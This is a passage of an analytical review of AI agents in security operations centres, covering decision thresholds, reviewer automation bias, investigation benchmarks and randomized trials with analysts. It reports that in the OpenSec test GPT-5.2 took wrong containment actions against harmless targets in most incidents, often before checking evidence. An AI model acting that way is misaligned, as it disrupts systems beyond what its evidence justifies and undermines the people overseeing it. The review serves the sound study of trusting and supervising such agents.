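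An agent near the threshold can also look for more evidence. Suppose a quick second check comes back positive for 80% of the flagged events that are real attacks and 10% of those that are harmless. A positive result would raise p from 32% to about 79%, well above the threshold for isolating the server. When an action is highly disruptive, running another query is often more useful than refining the threshold.

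### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires a probability, and an agent's confidence score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the alerts scored at 80% turn out to be attacks. If the agent assigns 90% to flags that are right only 32% of the time, it will isolate the server each time and lose money on average while appearing to follow the rule. The 32% is an average across flags, some nearly certain and others weak, so the rule works better with a separate probability for each flag, provided that someone has tested those probabilities against known outcomes.

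It also treats each decision separately, as if errors were independent. Suppose a faulty software update makes 200 servers look infected in the same way. An agent that judges each one infected will isolate all 200, and the damage will be worse than from 200 separate mistakes because no server is left to take over the work. A cap on isolations per hour would limit this but would also slow the response to a real outbreak. Correlated errors also make a second check less useful. If both checks in the last example rely on the same misleading log, the second adds nothing and p stays at 32%.

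Attackers can change both p and C. They can learn which behaviour raises a flag and avoid it, so the agent's catch rate falls below 95% without anyone noticing. With a threshold of 1%, a few suspicious logins may also be enough to lock an account, so an attacker could deliberately lock out the finance staff on payday. The $200 cost is based on mistakes that affect ordinary accounts at ordinary times, and an attacker has no reason to choose those.

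### When checking costs more than doing

An agent saves work only if checking its output costs less than doing the task. Lee and See note something similar about older machines: operators may leave automation they trust unused if the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Suppose an investigation takes T minutes by hand, checking the agent's version takes V minutes, and the analyst must redo a share e of cases because the check exposes an error. The agent saves her time when

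V + eT < T

If an investigation takes ten minutes, a check takes three, and one case in ten has to be redone, the analyst spends an average of four minutes per alert instead of ten. But if she has to rerun all the queries to verify the result, the checking time V is close to ten minutes and she saves almost no time. The agent's speed doesn't appear in the formula, and a report written in 60 seconds can take as long to verify as one written in half an hour.

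How long it takes to check an agent's claim depends on the claim. One lookup can confirm that an address belongs to a hosting firm. To confirm that no other account is affected, an analyst has to find out which logs the agent searched and whether they were complete. She can usually open and read the evidence behind a malicious verdict, but a benign verdict rests largely on what the agent didn't find.

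This is awkward because nearly all verdicts are benign. Checking the 971 unflagged alerts in the example at three minutes each would take about 49 hours and find half an attack on average, and no SOC would keep that up for long. A random sample of 100 of those alerts would have only about a 5% chance of including a missed attack. Accepting benign verdicts unread therefore saves the team the most time, but those are also the verdicts from which it learns least about the agent's errors. Planting simulated attacks among the alerts would measure those errors better, though real attackers may behave differently.

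### Automation bias and the tired reviewer

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe automation bias as the human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. Divided attention partly explains this tendency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on monitoring and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task. An analyst faces these conditions when an approval request appears while she has her own cases to investigate.

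In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate two ways in which a machine can mislead its user when it first fails after performing well. It can give wrong advice, which triggers automation bias if the user follows it, or it can give no advice when it should have, which exposes complacency because nothing prompts the user to look. In a SOC, an agent might mistakenly tell an analyst to isolate a server, or it might fail to flag an attack.

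Experience with a single agent can lead even a careful analyst into both over-reliance and disuse. If she rechecks every benign verdict in the example, she will find one error in about 1,900 checks, or 97 hours of work, and come to see checking as pointless. Two out of three flags are false, so she also gets used to dismissing them.

A trusting temperament may not cause people to miss automation failures. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a question for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. Hiring suspicious analysts therefore isn't an obvious way to catch more failures.

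The usual safeguard is to make a person approve each action, and the rule for autonomous action quietly assumes that this person is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer stops only a share q of the mistaken orders. Waiting for her then prevents only that share of C, and the threshold becomes

qC / (qC + L)

With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for isolating the server without approval is 33%. The probability that a flag indicates a real attack is 32%, so the agent should wait. If the reviewer stops only 90% of mistaken orders, the threshold falls to 31% and the agent should act immediately, because waiting for her approval would prevent about $30,400 of needless disruption per flag but cause about $32,400 of loss through delay. A reviewer who reads half the requests and approves the rest unread is far worse, since the SOC still bears the whole delay and gets at most half the protection.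 If she also refuses some orders against real attacks, waiting costs even more.

This is a better argument for protecting the reviewer's attention than for letting the agent isolate servers alone, since an average gain can hide occasional severe losses. If the SOC also required approval for account locks, it would delay actions that already pass the rule easily and fill the reviewer's queue with requests she has little reason to read.

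Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on the provider, although psychological research also traces the bias to individual, motivational and organisational causes that a provider doesn't control. They add that the bias is hard to prove in a given case because the correct decision is often unknown. A SOC manager can probably do more about the bias by changing shift lengths and workloads than a provider can by putting a warning on the agent's screen.

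### Confidence scores tied to the cost of errors

If reviewers have little attention to spare, the score on the screen could do more to direct it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a paper from January 2026, propose linking each score to the cost of being wrong. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Their threshold for escalating an alert has the same form as the rule for autonomous action:

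t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9.1%

C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative. They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network traffic records labeled harmless or malicious, and treated every record as an alert. Two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, supplied the probabilities, and the test involved no language-model agent.

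The paper compares three displays. The baseline shows only a label. The "misaligned" display shows raw confidence scores, and the "aligned" one shows calibrated scores, an uncertainty warning and a recommendation based on the 9.1% threshold. A fixed rule, rather than a person, made the analyst's decisions under each display.

| Display and simulated rule | Missed attacks (logistic regression) | Total cost (logistic regression) | Missed attacks (random forest) | Total cost (random forest) |
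|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: escalate at 50% or more | 23,693 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 286,034 |
| Misaligned: escalate at 70% or more | 32,490 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 282,771 |
| Aligned: escalate at 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the total penalty by a factor of about 6 for the logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, but false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396 and from 12,034 to 18,007, respectively. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because escalating at 9% must catch at least as many attacks as escalating at 50% on the same scores, and if each miss adds ten points, the total will tend to fall. The test changed the threshold and the calibration together, so it can't separate their effects.

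Other details weaken the case against raw scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that the misaligned display did worse than the baseline with both classifiers, but with the random forest it missed only 109 more attacks and had a slightly lower total cost. Their safety rule, which escalates any alert scored between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those alerts were already far above the 9.1% threshold.

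Attacks were also common in the data, numbering at least 32,490, since one rule missed that many. Scores calibrated on such a mix would be too high in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, so the team would have to recalibrate them on its own alerts before using the threshold.

The 70% rule is the largest assumption. It represents an analyst who sees a raw score and escalates only when it is high, but real analysts might distrust the score or check the underlying log. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test this, with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners who would triage the same alerts using all three displays. They left it to future work, citing limited resources and ethics review constraints.

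## Benchmark tests of investigation and response

How far to trust an agent depends on how often it is wrong, and a benchmark is an easy way to start measuring its error rate. A benchmark has three parts: evidence from an attack whose course the testers already know, a question or goal for the agent, and a rule for scoring the result. The score is based on an answer key, unlike CrowdStrike's 98%, which measures agreement with analysts.

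### From a known attack to a score

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a test built largely at Microsoft, uses eight simulated attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company for demonstrating security products. Each attack copies a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. The company's systems recorded the attacks in 57 log tables, mixed in with ordinary activity.

The questions come from a graph of each attack, which links every alert to the accounts, machines and internet addresses it mentions. A language model wrote each question from two alerts picked from the graph, using the first as background and one detail of the second as the answer. The shortest path between the two alerts serves as the reference solution. The graphs yielded 7,542 questions, and the test uses 589 of them.

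In one question, someone signs in from an anonymous internet address at 11:01 on 17 July 2024. The agent has to find the account behind a suspicious inbox rule in the same incident and give its security identifier (SID), the unique code that Windows assigns to an account. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, took 16 turns:

1. It listed the tables and searched the sign-in log, but used a column name that didn't exist.
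2. It looked up the right name and searched for the exact second of the sign-in, which returned nothing.
3. It widened the search to the whole day and found the user's ID.
4. It followed the user through the email logs to a message, and from the message to an alert.
5. It read a SID in the evidence attached to that alert and submitted it.

The SID matched the key, so the agent scored 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit if it contains findings from the reference solution. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. The reference solution here is to find the user's ID and then use it to look up the SID, so submitting the wrong SID with the right user ID would have scored 0.4.

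The agent received full marks for an incomplete investigation. The alert in step 4 concerned a click on a malicious link, and the agent never looked at the inbox rule in the published run. Its answer was right because the click and the rule involved the same account. An analyst who wanted to lock the account because of that rule would still have to find the rule.

The grading is also lenient, in that it accepts an answer naming two candidates if one of them is right. The security experts whom Wu and colleagues consulted considered it helpful to narrow a search to two addresses. That is fair when the answer is only a lead, but an agent that acted on both candidates would lock out an innocent person. GPT-4o compares the answers with the key because agents often ignore the required format. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of its judgments by hand and disagreed with none.

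### Scores for finding and reading evidence

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 0.582 and GPT-4o at 0.293. Because of the partial credit, Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly, and probably fewer. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both date from November 2025, so newer models may well do better. Results also varied by attack. Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an email fraud much like the accounts payable clerk's case, but 0.491 on an eight-hour intrusion in which the attackers evaded defences and compromised the company's domain.

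Part of the difficulty is navigating the database. The agent starts without a description of the tables, which have about 1,700 columns in total, and models whose queries succeeded more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.86). A commercial agent with ready-made tools for its own logs would avoid some of this difficulty, so the scores may understate what such a product can do.

Wu and colleagues also varied the logs available to GPT-4o, in runs of up to 15 turns:

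| Logs available | Only the period of the attack | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The middle row simulates an attack that triggered no detection rule, and it has the lowest scores. The bottom row has the highest scores, partly because the questions come from the alert tables, so removing the raw logs removes distractions. A good score on this benchmark is therefore better evidence that an agent can connect existing alerts than that it can find an intruder who triggered none. Searching all 44 days made less difference, probably because many questions include the time of the events.

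*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta and CrowdStrike, gives the model the evidence to read, so the model does not have to search for it. The test has 609 questions about logs of what malware did on an isolated test machine, and 588 about 45 published threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. All are multiple-choice questions, many with several correct options, and a model gets the point only if it selects every correct option and no others.

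The models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions correctly, compared with 0.63% and 1.7% for random guessing. They scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on the threat-intelligence questions when they received the reports as text instead of page images. Reasoning at length before answering helped models less than it does in mathematics or coding, and Deason and colleagues suspect that developers haven't trained them on this kind of analysis. The tested models predate Claude 4 and GPT-5. The malware results changed in October 2025, after a Microsoft team reported a bug in the scoring code, so figures quoted before then may be wrong.

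Every log in the malware test comes from real malware, and the questions concern details of its behaviour, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that a model misses two attacks in three. Deason and colleagues warn against reading the scores as predictions of accuracy in production. They recommend using them to compare models, and expect that organisations will still want tests based on their own data.

### From single steps to a complete response

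Responding to an incident requires many correct steps in a row. *IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this on 12 practice machines from cybersecurity training platforms. The researchers divided the work into 130 sub-tasks covering detection, response and recovery, and counted a machine as solved only if the model completed all of its sub-tasks. A human expert carried out the model's instructions without adding any judgment.

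OpenAI's GPT-o1 did best, completing 113 sub-tasks (87%), but it solved only 5 of the 12 machines. Machines average about 11 sub-tasks each, so if failures were random, an 87% success rate per sub-task would solve about 22% of machines, or two or three of the 12. GPT-o1 did somewhat better because its failures clustered on certain machines, but the 87% figure is still a poor guide to how often it completes all of a machine's sub-tasks.

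Wrong strategy was the most common cause of failure. Lin and colleagues attribute 74 of the five tested models' 174 failed sub-tasks to it, 30 to wrong commands and 24 to overlooked information. Their own system, IRCopilot, addresses this by dividing the work among four roles. A planner keeps a tree of finished and unfinished tasks, a generator turns the next task into commands, an analyst interprets the results, and a reflector checks the others for errors. With GPT-4o in all four roles, the system completed 128 sub-tasks, compared with 94 for GPT-4o alone. Without the planner, it completed 55, fewer than GPT-4o alone.

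Some of these successes may have come from published solutions in the models' training data, because in 27 of the 60 pairings of model and machine, the exercise appeared before the model's training data ended. But Lin and colleagues asked the models about specific cases and inspected their reasoning, and found no sign of prior knowledge.

IRCopilot was run five times on each of 35 machines, and a machine counted as solved if at least one run succeeded. The paper justifies this by noting that several people usually work on an incident and only one has to succeed. By the paper's run counts, 28 machines pass, though its text gives two fewer for one platform. But only 118 of the 175 runs (67%) succeeded, and the system solved just 13 machines all five times. The 67% is the more relevant figure for a SOC that gives an agent one attempt at a case. A SOC that allowed five attempts would still need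 someone to recognise the right one.

Some scores in ExCyTIn-Bench also depend on an answer key, which no SOC has during an attack. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times, but the answer key determined whether it needed another try.

Several agents might do better than one if they discuss the case as they go. Liu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, tested this with Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training response teams. The players have ten turns to uncover four hidden attack cards by choosing investigative procedures, and a 20-sided die decides whether each procedure works. Liu had teams of five GPT-4o agents play 20 games in each of six arrangements, with these numbers of wins:

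| Team | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised (a leader directs the others) | 14 | 13 |
| Decentralised (no leader) | 13 | 12 |
| Hybrid (experts with beginners) | 14 | 13 |

Liu credits the best results to clear leadership and simple communication, but the results don't support much of a conclusion. With 20 games per team, luck alone would typically change a team's result by about two wins, which is the whole range in the table. An ordinary procedure fails on half of all rolls, however well the agents reason. Also, 16 of the 120 games were invalid, for example because the agents ended them early. Without those games, the leaderless generalists come first, with 13 wins in 15 games.

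Access to reference material seems to matter more than team structure. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the agents could look up technical documentation or invented incident reports during the game. Their win rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on the team and the material.

### Tests in which the agent acts

None of these tests lets an agent alter a working business system, and most don't let it alter anything. Roy and Singh's AgentSOC also carried out its responses only as dry runs. In *OpenSec*, which tests restraint in containment, the agent does carry out containment actions, in constructed incidents.

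| Test | What the agent works with | What it can change | Newest model in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A copy of the logs | Nothing | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Deason and colleagues | Finished reports | Nothing | Older than Claude 4 and GPT-5 |
| Liu | A card game | Only the game | GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues | Practice machines | The machines, through a person who follows its instructions | GPT-o1 |

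*OpenSec* (2026) reports results for four leading models on 40 incidents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took at least one containment action in every incident, and at least one of these actions was wrong in 33 of the 40 incidents (82.5%). On average, it took its first containment action at about the fourth step. It fetched trusted evidence about the account, machine or other target before only 37.5% of its containment actions.

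All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they erred by also acting against harmless targets. An investigation benchmark would not measure this error, because an agent that names the right attacker gets full credit regardless of what else it would have shut down. The result strongly supports adding a policy check that blocks any containment order without evidence about its target.

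The 82.5% is the share of incidents with at least one mistake, so the share of wrong actions could be much lower. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The test doesn't weight mistakes by the harm they would cause. Its "blast radius" measure is the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, so needlessly blocking an address counts as much as needlessly isolating a payment server.

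### Between a score and a working SOC

All of these tests start after somebody has collected the evidence or set up the exercise. Sleeba C and Nath look at the earlier stage, when police officers with little technical training are the first to arrive at the scene of a cybercrime. The officers may have to rely on an employee's remark that files have strange new extensions. They must decide at once whether to disconnect the machine, and a step that looks sensible can destroy evidence. Switching off the machine erases its memory, possibly including the keys to decrypt the files, and installing antivirus software can overwrite traces of the attack.

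Official guidance also conflicts on whether to shut a machine down immediately to stop ransomware from spreading or isolate it from the network first. Sleeba C and Nath argue that current benchmarks are inadequate for this situation, and call for one that tests whether an AI system copes with naive questions and gives advice that preserves evidence for a court. A SOC has more expertise and better logs than a patrol officer, but it also receives vague reports from users and can lose evidence when a system overwrites old logs to save space. An agent that searches complete tables well may still be poor at deciding what data to save before those tables are built.

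A benchmark's files must also contain everything the agent needs. In the clerk's case, the deciding fact might be a holiday that only her manager knows about. Deason and colleagues hope to build a test of triage and response, but they note that analysts can reasonably disagree about which threat to handle first and that a realistic, complete picture of the business is hard to supply.

The tests of investigation and malware analysis leave out harmless alerts too. Wu and colleagues mix ordinary activity into their logs, but their questions start from alerts in a real attack, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing happened. An agent that treated every alert as a real attack would lose no points. The base-rate calculation depends heavily on how often an agent flags harmless events, and neither ExCyTIn-Bench nor CyberSOCEval measures this. A team could measure it by running the agent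 on a few thousand of its own closed alerts, as long as the team first rechecks a sample of the old verdicts.

Scoring rules can encourage agents to guess. ExCyTIn-Bench gives a score of 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to submit answers more often than some stronger ones, which Wu and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. A test meant to inform trust would penalise a wrong answer more than "I don't know", because in a SOC a wrong answer may close the case, while "I don't know" sends it to an analyst.

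Field evidence could fill some of these gaps, but there is little of it. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI for alert screening by where their evidence came from, and only a small subset had evidence from production or field use. Most of the studies they tabulate on linking alerts into incidents used public benchmarks or simulations. They call this a persistent gap because a system that does well on a fixed dataset may do worse as an organisation's data and working conditions change.

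A grader with an answer key catches every error the key covers, but an analyst has only the agent's report and whatever she has time to check. Two agents with the same score can therefore be very different to supervise, since one may make mistakes that are obvious from the log while the other may explain its mistakes convincingly. Lin and colleagues had a person at the keyboard but told that person to follow instructions without judging them, so their results can't show how many of the 30 failures from wrong commands an analyst would have stopped.

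## Controlled experiments with security analysts

Benchmark scores measure how often an agent is right, but not how analysts use its answers. To study that, researchers give an AI tool to some analysts but not others and compare their work on the same cases. If researchers assign the tool at random, the groups should be about equally skilled, so a difference in results probably comes from the tool. Most of these experiments have measured speed and accuracy. Few have included cases in which the AI is wrong, which are necessary for detecting over-reliance.

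### From chat assistants to an investigating agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Security Copilot, a chat assistant, on novices and security professionals from outside Microsoft. The participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. Both groups were faster and more accurate with the assistant. Microsoft's figures, reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*, show that analysts new to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate overall. Their accuracy improved by 73% on choosing remediation steps but only 11% on incident reports. *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* summarises the same kind of trial, which Microsoft ran with 147 security professionals.

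These trials are now mostly of historical interest, because an analyst working with an agent has to judge a series of steps she didn't choose.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry body, tested a product of this newer kind. In July and August 2025 it randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to two groups. One group used an agent from Dropzone AI. The other worked manually with AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, two standard security tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*.

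Every participant investigated two simulated alerts of the kind that lower tiers escalate. One involved unauthorised access to a storage area in Amazon's cloud, and the other a set of failed logins that suggested credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other sites. Scoring was based on ideal responses modelled by experts, with completeness measured against a seven-point list of investigative steps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, the full report includes the scoring rubrics and sample answers, so another team can try the exercise on its own staff.

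| Result | Storage alert | Login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed with the agent | 45% | 61% |
| Gain in accuracy, as the Alliance announced it | 22% | 29% |
| Accuracy with and without the agent, as Virtualization Review gives it | 97% and 86% | 85% and 81% |

The two rows on accuracy don't agree. A rise from 86% to 97% is 11 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms, and a rise from 81% to 85% is 4 points, or 5%. Both gains are far smaller than the announced ones. The calculated gain is also larger for the first alert, while the announced gain is larger for the second. The Alliance may have used "accuracy" for two different scores, but until that is clear, the speed result is safer to rely on.

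The benchmark's evidence on fatigue is weaker than it looks. Between the first alert and the second, completeness scores fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the assisted group. The assisted analysts' second reports were as long as their first or slightly longer, but covered fewer of the required steps. The second alert, a login alert, was a different type of case and may have been harder, which could explain some of the decline. Two investigations are also much less tiring than a full shift.

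### What the benchmark can't measure

Neither the Alliance's announcement nor Virtualization Review mentions a planted error or gives the agent's own accuracy. This omission matters more for trust than the disputed percentages. If the agent was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its findings without reading them would have scored at least as well as one who checked them, and in less time, so the experiment would have rewarded over-reliance and been unable to detect it. The assisted group's 85% on the login alert shows that there were still errors, but the published figures don't separate analysts who followed a wrong finding from those who misread a correct one.

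Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, which Virtualization Review interprets as a sign that the gains didn't come from over-reliance. But the ratings don't show whether analysts checked the agent's work, since an analyst who pasted a finding into her report without verifying it could be as confident as one who had verified it.

The choice of alerts also limits the result. The study covered escalated cases in which a person has to validate a malicious finding. Nearly all the alerts that reach a SOC are harmless, and the benchmark doesn't show how the same analysts would treat a long run of benign verdicts that included one missed attack.

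After the session, 94% of the assisted participants had a more positive view of AI in security, and on average they rated their willingness to recommend the product at 8.7 out of 10. The study's report, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), interprets these results as a sign of potential for rapid adoption. In Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*, several participants say the agent's summaries helped them organise their thoughts and reach the validation stage sooner. These are reasonable first impressions of a tool that had just saved them time, but they aren't evidence of calibrated trust, which analysts can develop only by seeing where the agent fails, perhaps over months.

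Dropzone's role is unclear. The Cloud Security Alliance states that the company supports the project as a corporate member but "has no influence on the content or editorial process" of its research, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Yet the same announcement presents the report as coming from both organisations. Dropzone AI (2025) describes the study as a partnership with the Alliance and, in the same release, as independent. Random assignment guards against bias in the comparison between the groups, whoever paid for the study, but not against bias in the choice of the two alerts, on which a vendor's product may do unusually well.

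### Wrong verdicts on purpose

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave professional analysts verdicts that he knew to be wrong. Bono works at Microsoft, and he tested the company's phishing agent before its general release on 167 analysts from outside the company. Each analyst triaged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The trial had three randomly assigned groups:

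- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email, and the emails it judged malicious came first.
- 59 analysts had their emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.
- 52 analysts had a random order and no help from AI.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono introduced some errors. He changed the verdict on some malicious emails to benign and attached an explanation that suited each message. For an email that impersonated Microsoft 365, he reused the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He also changed some correct benign verdicts to malicious. Every queue had one planted miss and one planted false alarm. Bono told the first group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which exactly matched the agent's accuracy in the queues. Payment depended on speed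 and accuracy, with four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who reached the same verdict after seeing it | Analysts who reached it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Benign, planted error | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the best experimental evidence so far of over-reliance among security analysts. Without AI, analysts missed 17% of these attacks. When the agent labeled the emails benign, they missed 46%, even though they knew that one benign verdict in twenty was wrong and were paid most for catching attacks. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

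However, deferring to the agent also reduced false alarms. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails. Over the 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts in each queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms, but they also missed 0.29 more attacks per queue, or one additional miss for roughly every 14 false alarms avoided. Deference is therefore a net benefit if a missed attack is treated as four times as bad as a false alarm, as in Bono's scoring, or ten times as bad, as Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed. Above a ratio of about 14 to one, it is a net harm, and one successful phishing email can easily cost a company more than 14 unnecessary checks.

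Bono also concludes that analysts didn't "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because the two groups accepted the planted false alarms at similar rates. The data support this less firmly, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm and each group had only about 50 people. The 6-point difference between the groups is compatible with anything from a modest decrease in wrongly accepted alarms to an increase of about 25 points. However, analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails when they had the agent's verdicts, which suggests that they investigated at least some of those verdicts.

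### Whether to read what the agent has cleared

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges benign, so analysts never see them. Bono sees the trial as support for this, because analysts mostly agree with the agent about benign emails anyway. But analysts disagreed with the agent on 54% of the malicious emails that the trial had deliberately labeled benign, and they can't catch such errors if the emails are closed before they read them.

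By his percentages, if an agent catches 80% of attacks, analysts who read only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the real attacks among them would catch roughly 70% of all attacks. If they also read the emails marked benign and recover 54% of the misses, the total rises to about 81%. In the trial, that extra reading would have taken around 36 minutes per queue, or a little over an hour for each attack recovered. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but nobody can examine an email's files in under two seconds, so the unit is surely minutes.) Attacks made up 20% of the trial's emails but only about 12% of the original sample, so each recovered attack would take longer in a live queue, though the extra reading would still be worthwhile for some companies.

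A less laborious option would be to show analysts a sample of the cleared emails without the agent's verdict. The group without AI recognised 83% of the emails that Bono used as planted misses. It also flagged many harmless emails, so someone would have to check the emails analysts flagged, but the sample would at least let the SOC estimate how often the agent misses attacks.

The protocol also accounts for most of the trial's best-known result, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that analysts read only flagged emails and that the agent makes no errors, as it made none on the original collection. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails marked benign and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. When the agent is 80% reliable and 20% of emails are malicious, the factor drops to 3.1. The claimed 77% improvement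 in accuracy also comes from the error-free case. It is an improvement in F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are real. With the less reliable agent, F1 improves by 48%, almost entirely because there are fewer false alarms, and the share of attacks caught does not change significantly.

Microsoft has since cited these results as coming from "independent" randomised studies. The author was not independent of the company, though the analysts were. He still published the result most damaging to the product, in enough detail for others to reach a different conclusion from his.

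In the trial, analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono attributes this to them spending more of their working day on reported phishing. He used experience only to adjust his estimates and didn't report whether junior analysts accepted more of the planted errors.

### Which errors people correct

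A much larger experiment outside security helps explain why people let an AI's errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, the workers saw a figure that supposedly came from an AI and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and deliberately made some wrong.

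Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through than the others, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong.

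A SOC has the same problem if closing an alert takes one click but overturning the agent's verdict takes a written explanation. Equal accuracy would not make up for this, because an unnecessary objection wastes minutes, while a wrong benign verdict that goes uncorrected may leave an attacker inside the network. It would be better to require about the same effort for either choice.

Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on effort. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In a SOC, an agent might similarly quote every log entry correctly but misinterpret a reused session token. An analyst who only checked the quotations against the log would miss this mistake.

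In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who viewed AI favourably let more errors through and were less accurate than sceptics. This contrasts with the 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, in which people with more complacent attitudes detected more automation failures. Neither experiment assigned attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants in the Beck experiment had answered the attitude survey, so it would be rash to select analysts by their attitude to AI. Still, the Beck result casts some doubt on whether the 94% in the Alliance's benchmark is good news.

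Two other manipulations had no clear effect. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three correct ones, but both groups handled the remaining tables about equally well. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either, though it was probably too small to show much about the effect of financial incentives.

People can also be too reluctant to take an AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public at identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then change their minds. Both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, and their rates of automation bias were only 9.0% and 3.9%. Bono's analysts saw the agent's verdict before they decided, whereas these participants answered first. Although these rates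 aren't directly comparable with Bono's 46%, the difference in procedure suggests that asking an analyst for her own judgment first might reduce over-reliance. However, she would then ignore some good advice, and the agent would save much less time.

### Evidence without a verdict

One response to an AI's errors is to improve the model. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to strengthen language models' reasoning about security. Another response is to change what the AI gives the analyst.

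Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested a system that makes no recommendation. It uses conventional machine learning, not a language-model agent. It selects the information about a network alert that seems most relevant and shows how strongly each item counts for or against each type of attack, and the user decides. Because the researchers couldn't readily recruit experts, they trained the system on simulated analysts and tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system.

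Each participant classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Correct answers | Seconds per alert | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 | 5.23 |
| Only the system's selection | 86.5% | 142 | 4.95 |
| The selection, with the option to change it | 65.4% | 183 | 4.94 |

With 13 people and four alerts each, the improvement in the second row means 45 correct answers instead of 34. Trust didn't rise with accuracy and was, if anything, slightly lower. People can evidently benefit from a tool without reporting more trust in it, which is another reason not to judge a tool by its users' ratings.

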